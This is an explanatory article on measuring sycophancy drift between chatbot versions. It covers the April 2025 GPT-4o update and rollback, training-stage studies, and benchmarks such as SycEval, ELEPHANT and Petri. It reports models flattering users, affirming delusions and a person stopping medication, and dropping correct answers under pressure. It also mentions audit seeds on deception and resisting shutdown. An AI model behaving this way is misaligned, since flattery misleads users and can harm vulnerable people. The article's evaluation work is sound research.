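# Detecting sycophancy drift across successive chatbot updates

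## What sycophancy drift is and how chatbot updates are tested

Sycophancy in a chatbot is a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. The companies that run chatbots replace or adjust the underlying model several times a year, and any of these changes can make the chatbot more or less sycophantic. Sycophancy drift is a change in sycophancy, in either direction, between versions of a deployed chatbot or within a single version over time. An update that makes a behaviour worse is called a regression. The best-known sycophancy regression came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later.

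### Two families of sycophancy

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for quite different behaviours. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether they were directed at the user's position or at the user as a person.

In the simplest case of giving way on a position, the chatbot abandons a correct fact. Someone asks for the capital of Australia, gets the answer Canberra, objects that it is surely Sydney, and the chatbot apologises and switches to Sydney. Validating the person means endorsing the user's plans, self-image or side in a quarrel. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, gives the example of a chatbot telling someone that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side of a fight.

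Researchers draw the line between the two families differently. Ye and colleagues count taking the user's side in a quarrel as a matter of position, since it is a view about who was right, while ELEPHANT, a widely used test of chatbots' advice, groups it with emotional validation. Either family can be overt (plain agreement, plain praise) or implicit, as when a reply leaves out criticism a friend would have offered. Most research has covered overt sycophancy, which is easier to study. Of the 70 papers, 44 dealt with openly giving in on checkable claims and 12 with overt praise of the user's abilities or character.

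Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers. About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed only weakly with one another about how sycophantic each of 24 specific behaviours was. This disagreement affects testing. SycEval, which tests whether models abandon answers after a factual rebuttal, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered, while ELEPHANT ranked Gemini as the least. An update could therefore improve a chatbot on one test and worsen it on the other, and a company that tracked only one test would miss the other result.

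### What an update changes

A production update is any change to the model or its settings that reaches ordinary users. The most extensive updates involve new training, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. Engineers start from a base model, a network trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. They fine-tune it on ideal replies written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

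A reward signal can represent correctness, safety, or whether users like the reply. The choice and relative weights of the signals shape the result, so adding a new signal reduces the influence of the old ones even if they are unchanged. OpenAI's engineers often test many small adjustments separately and then merge them into one model, so they first test the combination as a finished candidate. In GPT-4o's first year in ChatGPT, the company released five major updates of this sort, all under the same name.

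A company can change a chatbot without training anything. One way is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, which takes minutes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company used a system prompt update on 22 January 2026 to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Other settings matter too, and a company can change them by accident. When OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning before it answers on 10 January 2026, it unintentionally lowered a longer reasoning-time setting as well, which it restored on 4 February.

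Comparing chatbot versions requires knowing which model a name refers to. Some names refer to one fixed model, often with a date attached, while others are labels that the company moves from one model to another. OpenAI's *chat-latest* page describes a name that gives outside developers access to the model then running in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows this name moving to a new model on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A researcher who tested it in September and again in late November would have measured two different models under the same name. Anthropic's model names for outside developers, from the Claude 4.6 generation on, each refer to one fixed snapshot, and a new version gets a new name.

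A company can change a chatbot's system prompt while keeping the same model snapshot, so "version" is best taken to mean the model together with its system prompt and settings.

### Measuring drift

Take a version v and a set of prompts D. A grader, which is usually another language model working from written criteria, gives each reply a score, say 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if it isn't. S(v, D) is the average of those scores over the prompts in D. Drift proper compares two versions on the same prompts:

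S(v2, D) − S(v1, D)

A company watching its live service sees something else. The old version answered last season's messages and the new version answers this season's, so the dashboard shows S(v2, D2) − S(v1, D1). Adding and subtracting S(v2, D1) splits that figure in two:

S(v2, D2) − S(v1, D1) = [S(v2, D1) − S(v1, D1)] + [S(v2, D2) − S(v2, D1)]

The left-hand bracket is drift, measured on the old prompts, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of changes in what people ask. The two can differ widely, as an invented example shows.

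| | Sycophantic replies to factual questions | Sycophantic replies to personal questions | Personal questions as a share of all | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, spring | 5% | 25% | 10% | 7.0% |
| Version 2, autumn | 4% | 20% | 40% | 10.4% |

Version 2 is less sycophantic on both kinds of question, but the average rose by 3.4 points. Version 2 would have scored 5.6% on the spring prompts, so the drift is −1.4 points. The other +4.8 points come from users asking a larger share of personal questions. A change in the mix of questions can also hide an increase in sycophancy. Suppose version 2 were worse on both kinds of question, at 6% and 30%, while personal questions fell to one in twenty. The average would be 7.2%, so close to the old 7.0% that the change would probably go unnoticed.

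Drift also depends on which prompts the tester picks. On the autumn prompts, the improvement from version 1 to version 2 in the table is 2.6 points instead of 1.4, because those prompts contain more of the questions on which version 2 improved most.

Sycophancy rates in real traffic vary by topic. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over roughly 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It marked 9% of them as sycophantic overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the total. If that share doubled and nothing else changed, including the model, the overall rate would rise from 9% to about 11%.

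In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) write X → Y for model X answering conversations that people had with model Y, which separates the source of the replies from the source of the prompts. Working at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several releases. For the typical category, the rate varied more within the life of one release than it changed from one release to the next. The change of release mattered more only for the categories that moved most. They note that part of the variation within a release probably comes from system prompt updates. Their categories cover disallowed content and misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and sycophancy isn't among them by name. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect sycophancy to be steadier,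 so a before-and-after comparison of live averages looks like weak evidence of drift unless the jump is large.

The split also has a weakness in long conversations, because what the user writes depends on what the chatbot wrote before. A more flattering version may draw people into more personal talk, and the formula would then count part of the model's effect as a change in the prompts.

### Why any update can move the score

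Evidence from open models indicates that training doesn't always push sycophancy in the same direction, which makes it harder to police. Developers of these models publish saved copies, or checkpoints, from several stages of training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measured sycophancy in 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, where a lineage is the path from the earliest training to a released model.

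Their test begins with a short moral account, such as one about a person who baked peanuts into cookies for a friend because the friend was deathly allergic. The experimenters write the assistant's verdict themselves and run every account with both "wrong" and "acceptable". The user then either states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark. The score is the probability that the model reverses the verdict after the opposing opinion minus the probability that it does so after the neutral remark, so 0 means the opinion made no difference.

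In OLMo-3 7B the score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when its developers introduced data containing instructions. In Apertus v1 8B it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Post-training the OLMo-3 7B base lowered the score in the released Instruct model and raised it in the released Think model, by about 0.15 or less. Across 29 lineages the median change between base and release was 0.11, with the score rising in some and falling in others. Huang and Cai could not isolate the cause because data, objectives and length of training all change together from stage to stage.

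Averages also don't show which questions are most affected by pressure. Hermes-3 and Meta's Instruct model were both trained from the Llama-3.1 8B base. On the peanut story, the opposing opinion raised the chance of a reversal from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's model. A new version could therefore match the old one on S(v, D) while failing on different prompts. How likely this is seems to depend on how the company built the update. Huang and Cai listed the fifth of questions on which Tülu-3 70B was most sensitive to pressure. The list for its preceding training stage shared 90% of those questions, and the list for another model trained from the same base shared 50%. So a light final round of training probably leaves a model sensitive on mostly the same questions, while a new round from the base model may well change them.

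In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions to test 13 checkpoints from five lineages, and separated two behaviours that earlier work had treated as one. The first was shifting towards an answer suggested in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", which every base model already did. The second was dropping a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative. The base models they could measure mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint dropped correct answers more often than its base did, and the released models gave up over half of the correct answers that they had held least firmly. In the Tülu-3 family, the second behaviour was worst straight after supervised fine-tuning and then declined, while in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage.

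Yao and colleagues also warn that the usual score, the share of answers that flip, depends partly on the model's confidence. An answer flips only if the push from the user's suggestion is at least as large as the lead that the model's own answer had over the suggested one. A push of 2 flips an answer with a lead of 1 but not one with a lead of 3. Post-training multiplied the lead by between two and twenty. An update that only made a model more confident would therefore lower its sycophancy score on many tests, and it would also make the model's wrong answers harder to correct.

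Huang and Cai found that most lineages reverse verdicts under pressure before post-training begins, whereas Yao and colleagues found little of this in base models when the user simply objects. The results probably differ because Huang and Cai planted the verdict, while Yao and colleagues let the model defend its own answer. Early models can readily reverse a planted verdict even without pressure. At the end of OLMo-3 7B's first stage of pretraining, the chance of a reversal was 0.46 even after the neutral remark. Both studies used forced choices with open models, and neither measured flattery or emotional validation, so it is less clear how training changes these behaviours.

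### Four kinds of test

An offline evaluation runs the model on a fixed set of prompts, with no live users, and a grader scores the replies. In a spot check, or "vibe check", an experienced tester talks freely with a candidate model and judges it by feel. An A/B test gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares their ratings and habits with those of people who still have the old one. A long-term user study follows the same people for weeks or months to see how their beliefs, habits and relationships change.

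OpenAI used offline evaluations, spot checks and A/B tests to vet its updates in 2025. Of the four methods, only offline evaluations directly measure drift itself, and only on the prompts their designers thought to include. An A/B test controls for changes in the mix of questions because both groups use the chatbot over the same weeks, but its standard measures record what users like, and users may like being flattered. A spot check can catch something nobody had thought to score, but it produces no number to weigh against good scores from other tests. The case for long-term studies is that, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own work, transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people went on to do.

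## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had last updated it on 27 March, and the next candidate did well enough in the company's checks for OpenAI to release it.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished on 25 April. That day's release notes listed better judgement about when to save memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin (2025) reported that OpenAI published no test results with the update because the improvements were harder to quantify than usual.

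Altman replied the same day to a user on X who had written that the model was "feeling very yes-man like lately". He agreed and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by 26 April he had also conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. The word "lately" makes it doubtful that the user was reacting to an update that had only just arrived. The complaint fits the March version at least as well.

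Over the weekend, users posted many screenshots on X and Reddit. One person asked in deliberately misspelled English what their IQ was, and ChatGPT estimated 130 to 145. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) reproduces an exchange in which a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet" and ChatGPT warmly encouraged them. VentureBeat (2025) described a prompt written as if by someone who had stopped taking medication and had left their family over radio signals coming through the walls, to which ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

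People who already suspected the model of flattery made up the IQ and medication prompts to test it, choosing messages to which the sensible reply was obvious. They had no access to OpenAI's data, but within about three days of the release they had improvised a sycophancy test that worked roughly like an offline evaluation.

Screenshots are poor measurements because a reader can't tell how many attempts came before the one shown or what the chatbot had stored about that user. The Star's reporter tried a similar prompt and got a milder answer, possibly because OpenAI had already changed the model. Anyone who wanted to measure the faulty version properly had only a few days to do it, and launch reports conflict on whether outside developers could reach it. Neowin wrote that they could not yet, while The Decoder wrote that the name developers use for ChatGPT's current model still pointed to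 the newest version.

On Sunday 27 April Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt. Someone extracted the old and new prompts, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) published a comparison. It showed that OpenAI had dropped an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and added one against "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, said that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so the old prompt seemed to be the cause.

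Willison later added that OpenAI had ruled out the prompt's "vibe" line as the cause of the sycophancy, and that other observers remembered the phrase from much earlier. OpenAI used the new prompt as a stopgap while it restored the previous model. Outsiders probably focused on the prompt because they could compare its two versions but had no way to compare two training runs.

OpenAI started the full rollback on Monday 28 April and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Free users had the older model by Tuesday, and paying users followed. Everyone was on it by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. OpenAI published a short account of the failure that day and a much longer one on Friday 2 May.

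### OpenAI's explanation of the cause

In its short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little thought to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its more specific 2 May account explained that the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had made the model sycophantic. One of them was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually marks a real fault, but users also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

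A hypothetical example shows how changes that look harmless can add up to this. Suppose the combined reward signals score an honest reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and three planned changes each cut that lead by 0.08. The honest reply's lead falls to 0.12 with one change and 0.04 with two. With all three, the flattering reply scores 0.04 higher, and reinforcement learning starts pushing the model towards flattery. Engineers who tested each change separately would see an honest model every time, and would miss the problem unless they also measured how much the lead had shrunk.

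OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part". It did not report retraining the model with one change left out at a time, which would separate their effects. It said that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) wrote in *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the teams that analyzed the update found that training had relied too heavily on exchanges that users liked. Nathan Lambert (2025), who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, guessed in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI had trained a second model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up, and that this signal was easier for GPT-4o to satisfy than the others.

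It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the thumbs data this way before, despite collecting it for years. But in its first account, OpenAI described teaching its models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as ordinary practice. Both could be true if the ratings had previously entered training indirectly and became a separate reward signal only in April. If they had been shaping GPT-4o for longer, earlier updates may also have drifted toward sycophancy.

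### What the checks showed before launch

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and reconstructed how the company chose this version. Engineers built many candidates from slightly different recipes, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, and gave those to some users in A/B tests. One candidate, known internally as HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

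The A/B test helped to pick the model as well as to check it. If flattery raises approval and return visits, choosing among candidates on those measures will tend to favour a flattering one, even if nobody at the company wants flattery. OpenAI had four kinds of evidence in total.

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
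| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | No reported obstacle to launch |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users liked the new version |
| Spot checks | Experienced testers' overall impression | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |

None of OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as replies that encourage unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made this research part of the release process. It did test for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to monitor overall progress than to stop a launch.

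The update violated OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. The spec already had a section discouraging sycophancy, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries noted that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022 and that OpenAI was working on its own when it released the update.

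OpenAI and the Times give different accounts of the spot checks. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing because some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

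According to OpenAI, the people deciding on the launch had only a vague unease to go on, but employees said that some staff had identified the problem as sycophancy beforehand. Both accounts could be true, because a discussion on Slack may never have reached the formal review. It seems likely that at least some staff did identify the problem before release, since the employees' account is more detailed and OpenAI itself wrote that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

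### The decision to launch

OpenAI later said it had to decide whether to hold back a model with good evaluations and A/B results solely because of expert testers' subjective impressions. It launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision the company now calls "the wrong call". The testers had noticed something that the other measures did not detect. The offline evaluations were neither broad nor deep enough to catch sycophantic behaviour, and the A/B test lacked signals that would have shown it.

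Lambert was more forgiving. He estimated that a company like OpenAI checks on the order of hundreds of signals before a release, and nearly all of these looked strong. AI researchers make their living by improving measurable scores, and models that feel slightly odd are common. Many programmers, for instance, thought Anthropic's Claude 3.7 behaved more strangely than its predecessor. A company that halted a release whenever a model felt odd would do so often, so some reluctance makes sense.

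The defence is weaker than it looks. Scores for mathematics and coding would probably have been much the same for a flattering model as for a candid one, so they were almost no evidence about the testers' complaint. A flattering model is also more likely to do well in an A/B test that counts user ratings and return visits, so the good A/B result should, if anything, have made the complaint more believable. Willison similarly thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the people who had talked to the model.

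Other explanations concern wider conditions at OpenAI. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, placed the launch in the context of a year of departures from the company's safety teams and a Financial Times report, two weeks before the update, that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources for safety testing. These conditions may have contributed, but the link to HH is circumstantial, and more time would have helped only if somebody had spent it on testing for sycophancy.

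### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

The two accounts together contained about a dozen commitments. The ones most relevant to catching the next regression are below, with what later documents show about them.

| Promise | Later record |
|---|---|
| Behaviour problems can block a launch, even when A/B results look good | No trace in OpenAI's release notes up to August 2026, where a blocked model would be unlikely to appear anyway |
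| An opt-in "alpha" phase, "in some cases", for users who want to give feedback before release | No mention in the same release notes |
| Sycophancy tests as part of the deployment process | OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Notice of even subtle updates, with known limitations | Partly kept |
| More weight on long-term user satisfaction in training | No published detail |
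| More user control over personality | Kept: by January 2026 users could choose a style and adjust warmth and emoji use |

The release notes are the easiest of these to check. Before the incident they could be very thin. In August 2024 OpenAI described one GPT-4o update as "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and admitted that it couldn't say exactly how the replies differed. The 2026 entries usually describe how the model's behaviour was meant to change. On 16 March 2026, for example, OpenAI said it was cutting teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe" from GPT-5.3 Instant. But the short entries for these everyday models contain no figures and lack the promised section on known limitations. On 3 March 2026 OpenAI said that the same model would give fewer unnecessary caveats. That could mean less padding or less candour, and readers can't tell which from the notes.

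OpenAI also released some changes without notice. On 6 June 2025, about five weeks after promising to announce even subtle updates, it said it was rolling back a version of o4-mini that it had deployed less than a week earlier. The release notes have no entry for the deployment itself. The January 2026 cut to GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time appears only in an entry dated 4 February.

The o4-mini case is a more encouraging example of detection. OpenAI's automated monitoring picked up a rise in content flags, and the company withdrew the model without waiting for an outcry. OpenAI already had a tool for detecting this fault, whereas it had none for sycophancy in April.

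The promise about long-term satisfaction is harder to judge because OpenAI hasn't described how it now weights feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue both long-term satisfaction and daily use, but daily use is similar to the kind of measure on which HH had won.

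### How far to trust the account

Nearly everything public about the causes comes from OpenAI. It released no evaluation scores for HH or the version before it and no transcripts from the A/B test, and it did not say how many people took part. Its account therefore doesn't show how much sycophancy rose. The Times investigation is the main independent check, but it is limited because some of its sources spoke anonymously and others with OpenAI's approval. In July 2025 Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had neither published technical details of its fixes nor arranged independent verification. Georgetown Law also listed open questions, such as how the update had scored against earlier models, what threshold it had to meet, and who approved it.

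Some of the answers may come from the courts or regulators. On 12 June 2026, a bipartisan group of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

Still, the 2 May account is easier to believe where it goes against OpenAI's interest. The company had no obvious reason to falsely admit that it had no sycophancy test or that it overruled its testers. Claims that soften the story, above all that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, call for more caution.

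### Was it an accident, and was it new?

Lambert wrote that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought the flattery was intentional and that OpenAI withdrew it only because of the backlash. According to The Decoder, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin argued that developers had trained ChatGPT to flatter because users react badly to honest analysis of their personalities. Emmett Shear, OpenAI's chief executive for three days in 2023, thought the flattery could arise without bad intent. VentureBeat quoted him calling sycophancy "the inevitable result of shaping LLM personalities using A/B tests and controls" and saying the same thing was happening at Microsoft Copilot.

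Lambert attributed the update's sycophancy to errors in training and evaluation. After talking to leading people who do this work at several laboratories, he said that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". The Times, however, found that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for ChatGPT. Both can be true if the people who train candidate models don't aim for retention but the people who choose between them do. In that case, Shear's view comes closest to what OpenAI and its employees have described.

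It is also unclear how many users disliked the update. The journalist Kelsey Piper compared it to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that won taste tests and then failed with the public. In remarks quoted by Nolan, Piper suggested that flattering answers probably win when a user sees two side by side, but become tiresome when every answer flatters. That would explain why the update did well in the A/B test and then drew an outcry. But Goedecke pointed out that the developers complaining on Twitter do not represent most of OpenAI's users. The A/B test may have correctly measured what the majority liked. The better reason for the rollback was the one OpenAI gave on 2 May, that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. That reason would hold even if the update had been popular.

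The rollback may have fixed less than it seemed to. OpenAI described the restored model as having "more balanced" behaviour, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries count that model, the late March version known internally as GG, among the sycophantic ones. Altman had also blamed "the last couple of" updates. In March, he and other company leaders had received a run of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI restored GG because going back further would have lost the March gains in mathematics, science and coding. Nobody has published a score for how sycophantic GG was, so the case against it rests on testimony and user reports.

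If that testimony is right, the April update was the last and most visible step in a longer rise in sycophancy. A developer can miss such a rise if it compares each candidate only with the version it replaces. Suppose it tolerates increases of up to two points as noise. Five updates that each add two points would all pass, and the chatbot would end up ten points more sycophantic than it began. To see the whole rise, the developer also has to keep an older version and run the same prompts on it.

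## Offline tests with fixed prompts

OpenAI's release checks in April 2025 didn't include a sycophancy test, but a basic one is simple to build. To test whether a chatbot overpraises people's work, a tester could collect 100 weak cover letters and write two prompts for each. The neutral prompt only asks whether the letter is ready to send. The pressured prompt adds that the user spent three weeks on it and thinks it's the best thing they have ever written. The tester sends all 200 prompts to the model, each in a new conversation, and a grader gives each reply a 1 if it calls the letter ready and a 0 if it doesn't. If the model approves 10% of the letters after the neutral prompt and 28% after the pressured one, the added details raised the approval rate by 18 points.

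A model may approve weak letters simply because it is a poor judge of letters, so the tester needs the neutral prompt as a baseline. Subtracting the neutral rate removes that effect, but it can also hide flattery. If an update raises the two rates to 25% and 43%, the gap is still 18 points, although the chatbot now approves far more weak letters whether or not the user seeks praise. A tester who tracked only the gap would report no drift. It is safer to record both rates and compare them with an outside reference, such as a correct answer or people's responses to the same question.

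*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) lists tests that apply other forms of pressure, including giving the user an invented identity, asking "Are you sure?", planting misleading keywords in the question and making false statements about an image.

### Objecting to an answer

When a question has a known answer, the tester can argue with the model and see whether it gives way. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) put 500 algebra problems and 500 medical questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Another version of GPT-4o compared each reply with the reference answer. The researchers then objected to every reply, defending a wrong answer if the model had been right and the right answer if it had been wrong.

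The objections came in four strengths, the weakest of which only stated that the model was wrong. The next added an appeal to the speaker's credibility, the third added a justification, and the strongest added a citation with an abstract. A small model, Llama 3 8B, wrote the supporting material. The researchers used each objection both as a follow-up in the same conversation and as a standalone message that contradicted the answer in advance. This gave eight objections to each of 3,000 answers, or 24,000 queries, from which they kept 15,345 usable replies.

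The models changed their answers in 58.19% of replies. Most changes were "progressive", from a wrong answer to a right one (43.52% of replies), and the rest were "regressive", from right to wrong (14.66%). Plain objections produced the most progressive changes, and objections with citations produced the most regressive ones. Medical questions accounted for 1,719 of the 2,250 regressive changes. A model can redo algebra when challenged, but it has less to check its answer against when a user disputes a medical fact. Some of the medical changes may also come from the grader, whose definition of "incorrect" included incomplete answers.

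The 58% figure is a poor measure of drift because it mixes useful corrections with harmful changes, and the mix depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. For example, suppose a model gives way 70% of the time when it is wrong and 30% of the time when it is right. If it initially answers 40% of questions correctly, it changes its answer in 54% of all cases and abandons a correct answer in 12% (the regressive rate). If an update raises its initial accuracy to 70% without changing how readily it gives way, the overall rate falls to 42% and the regressive rate rises to 21%. The share of correct answers that the model abandons stays at 30%, so it is the better measure to track.

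A model that gives way to a user isn't always being sycophantic. A model that can't look up a citation might reasonably take it seriously, so the regressive changes after fake abstracts may show gullibility more than eagerness to please. Batzner and colleagues also point out that tests like "Are you sure?" can't separate sycophancy from ordinary instability. SycEval has this problem because it lacks a neutral second message, like the one Huang and Cai used, for measuring how often a model would change its answer anyway.

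### Advice without a right answer

People often ask chatbots about quarrels, careers and relationships, where there is no reference answer. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) argues for measures that work in such cases. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) based their measure on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. They count a reply as socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much.

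GPT-4o again grades each reply, checking for three behaviours. The researchers scored human replies to the same prompts in the same way. On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, the scores for people differed greatly from the average for 11 models.

| Behaviour | What the grader looks for | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Affirms the user's feelings or perspective | 22% | 72% |
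| Indirectness | Hedges or makes vague suggestions when clear guidance is possible | 21% | 84% |
| Framing | Accepts the user's account of the situation without questioning it | 60% | 88% |

The study used two more sets of prompts on which affirmation is harder to defend. The first has 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged that these posters were. Models scored 46 points higher than people on this set. The second has 3,777 statements that rest on a shaky assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". Models did not challenge the assumption in 86% of cases.

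A model's score is the average, over all prompts, of its own label minus the human label for the same prompt:

score = average of (model's label − human label)

The human labels don't change between versions, so they cancel out when a tester compares two versions on the same prompts. Drift is the change in the model's validation rate. The human baseline helps a company decide how much validation is too much, but it isn't needed to detect an increase.

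A model that sides with a Reddit poster could have different morals from Reddit's readers rather than being sycophantic. To address this, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which readers had cleared the poster, and used GPT-4o to rewrite each story from the other party's point of view. They then asked the tested models for only a verdict on each version. A model with a consistent view of the conflict should clear only one party, but on average the models cleared both in 48% of cases, ranging from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B. This is probably the benchmark's most convincing result, because it doesn't depend on agreement about who was right.

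The other three measures are easier to dispute. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that emotional validation can be kind and indirectness can be polite. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, experts reliably recognised open flattery as sycophantic but disagreed about softened feedback and a deferential tone. A company that used ELEPHANT would therefore benefit from tracking each measure separately.

### Why the rankings disagree

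SycEval's and ELEPHANT's rankings of Gemini conflict less than they seem to. SycEval tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and ELEPHANT tested Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini also ranked as the most sycophantic model in SycEval only because of its progressive changes (from wrong answers to right ones), at 53.22%. Its rate of regressive changes (from right answers to wrong ones) was the lowest of the three models, at 9.25%, against 14.40% for GPT-4o and 18.31% for Claude Sonnet. Gemini may have had fewer right answers to lose, but a ranking by regressive changes alone would have made it the least sycophantic model, as in ELEPHANT.

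Other evidence that tests can conflict is stronger. Cheng and colleagues note that Llama 8B had twice the factual sycophancy rate of Llama 70B in earlier research, but the two scored similarly on ELEPHANT. Results can also vary between prompt sets within one benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B was only 29 points more validating than people in general advice, the smallest gap among the 11 models, but 71 points more validating when the user had done something wrong.

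### Letting a model play the user

SycEval and ELEPHANT cover at most one exchange and an objection, but flattery can build up over a long conversation. A tester can't write the user's tenth message in advance, because it depends on the model's ninth reply. In a simulated-user audit, another model writes the user's messages as the conversation goes along. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for these audits, in October 2025 and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for testing AI.

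In Petri, the researcher writes a "seed", a short description of a scenario. An auditor model turns the seed into a plan, invents a user, drafts a system prompt and talks to the model under test, called the target. If the target pushes back, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different message. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, conversations run to 30 turns by default, and the judge gives scores from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions, each with a written justification that cites particular messages. One dimension is unprompted sycophancy by the target, and one of the built-in seeds tests for sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode.

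In its first run, Anthropic tried 111 seeds on 14 models. On a scale from 0 to 1, average sycophancy ranged from about 0.007 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 0.038 for Claude Opus 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scores for encouraging a user's delusions ranged from about 0.002 to 0.025. These scores are low partly because most seeds were about other things, such as deception or resisting shutdown. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that scores are mainly useful for comparing models, since their absolute values depend on how many seeds could bring out the behaviour. Doubling the number of sycophancy seeds would raise almost every model's average even if the models stayed the same.

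Petri 2.0 ran 181 seeds with two different auditors, which gave 362 transcripts per model. Judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored each transcript, for 1,086 scores in total. Using judges from three companies makes it less likely that a judge's bias toward its own maker's style decides the result. But the three scores for each transcript aren't independent, so the effective sample size is much closer to 362 than to 1,086.

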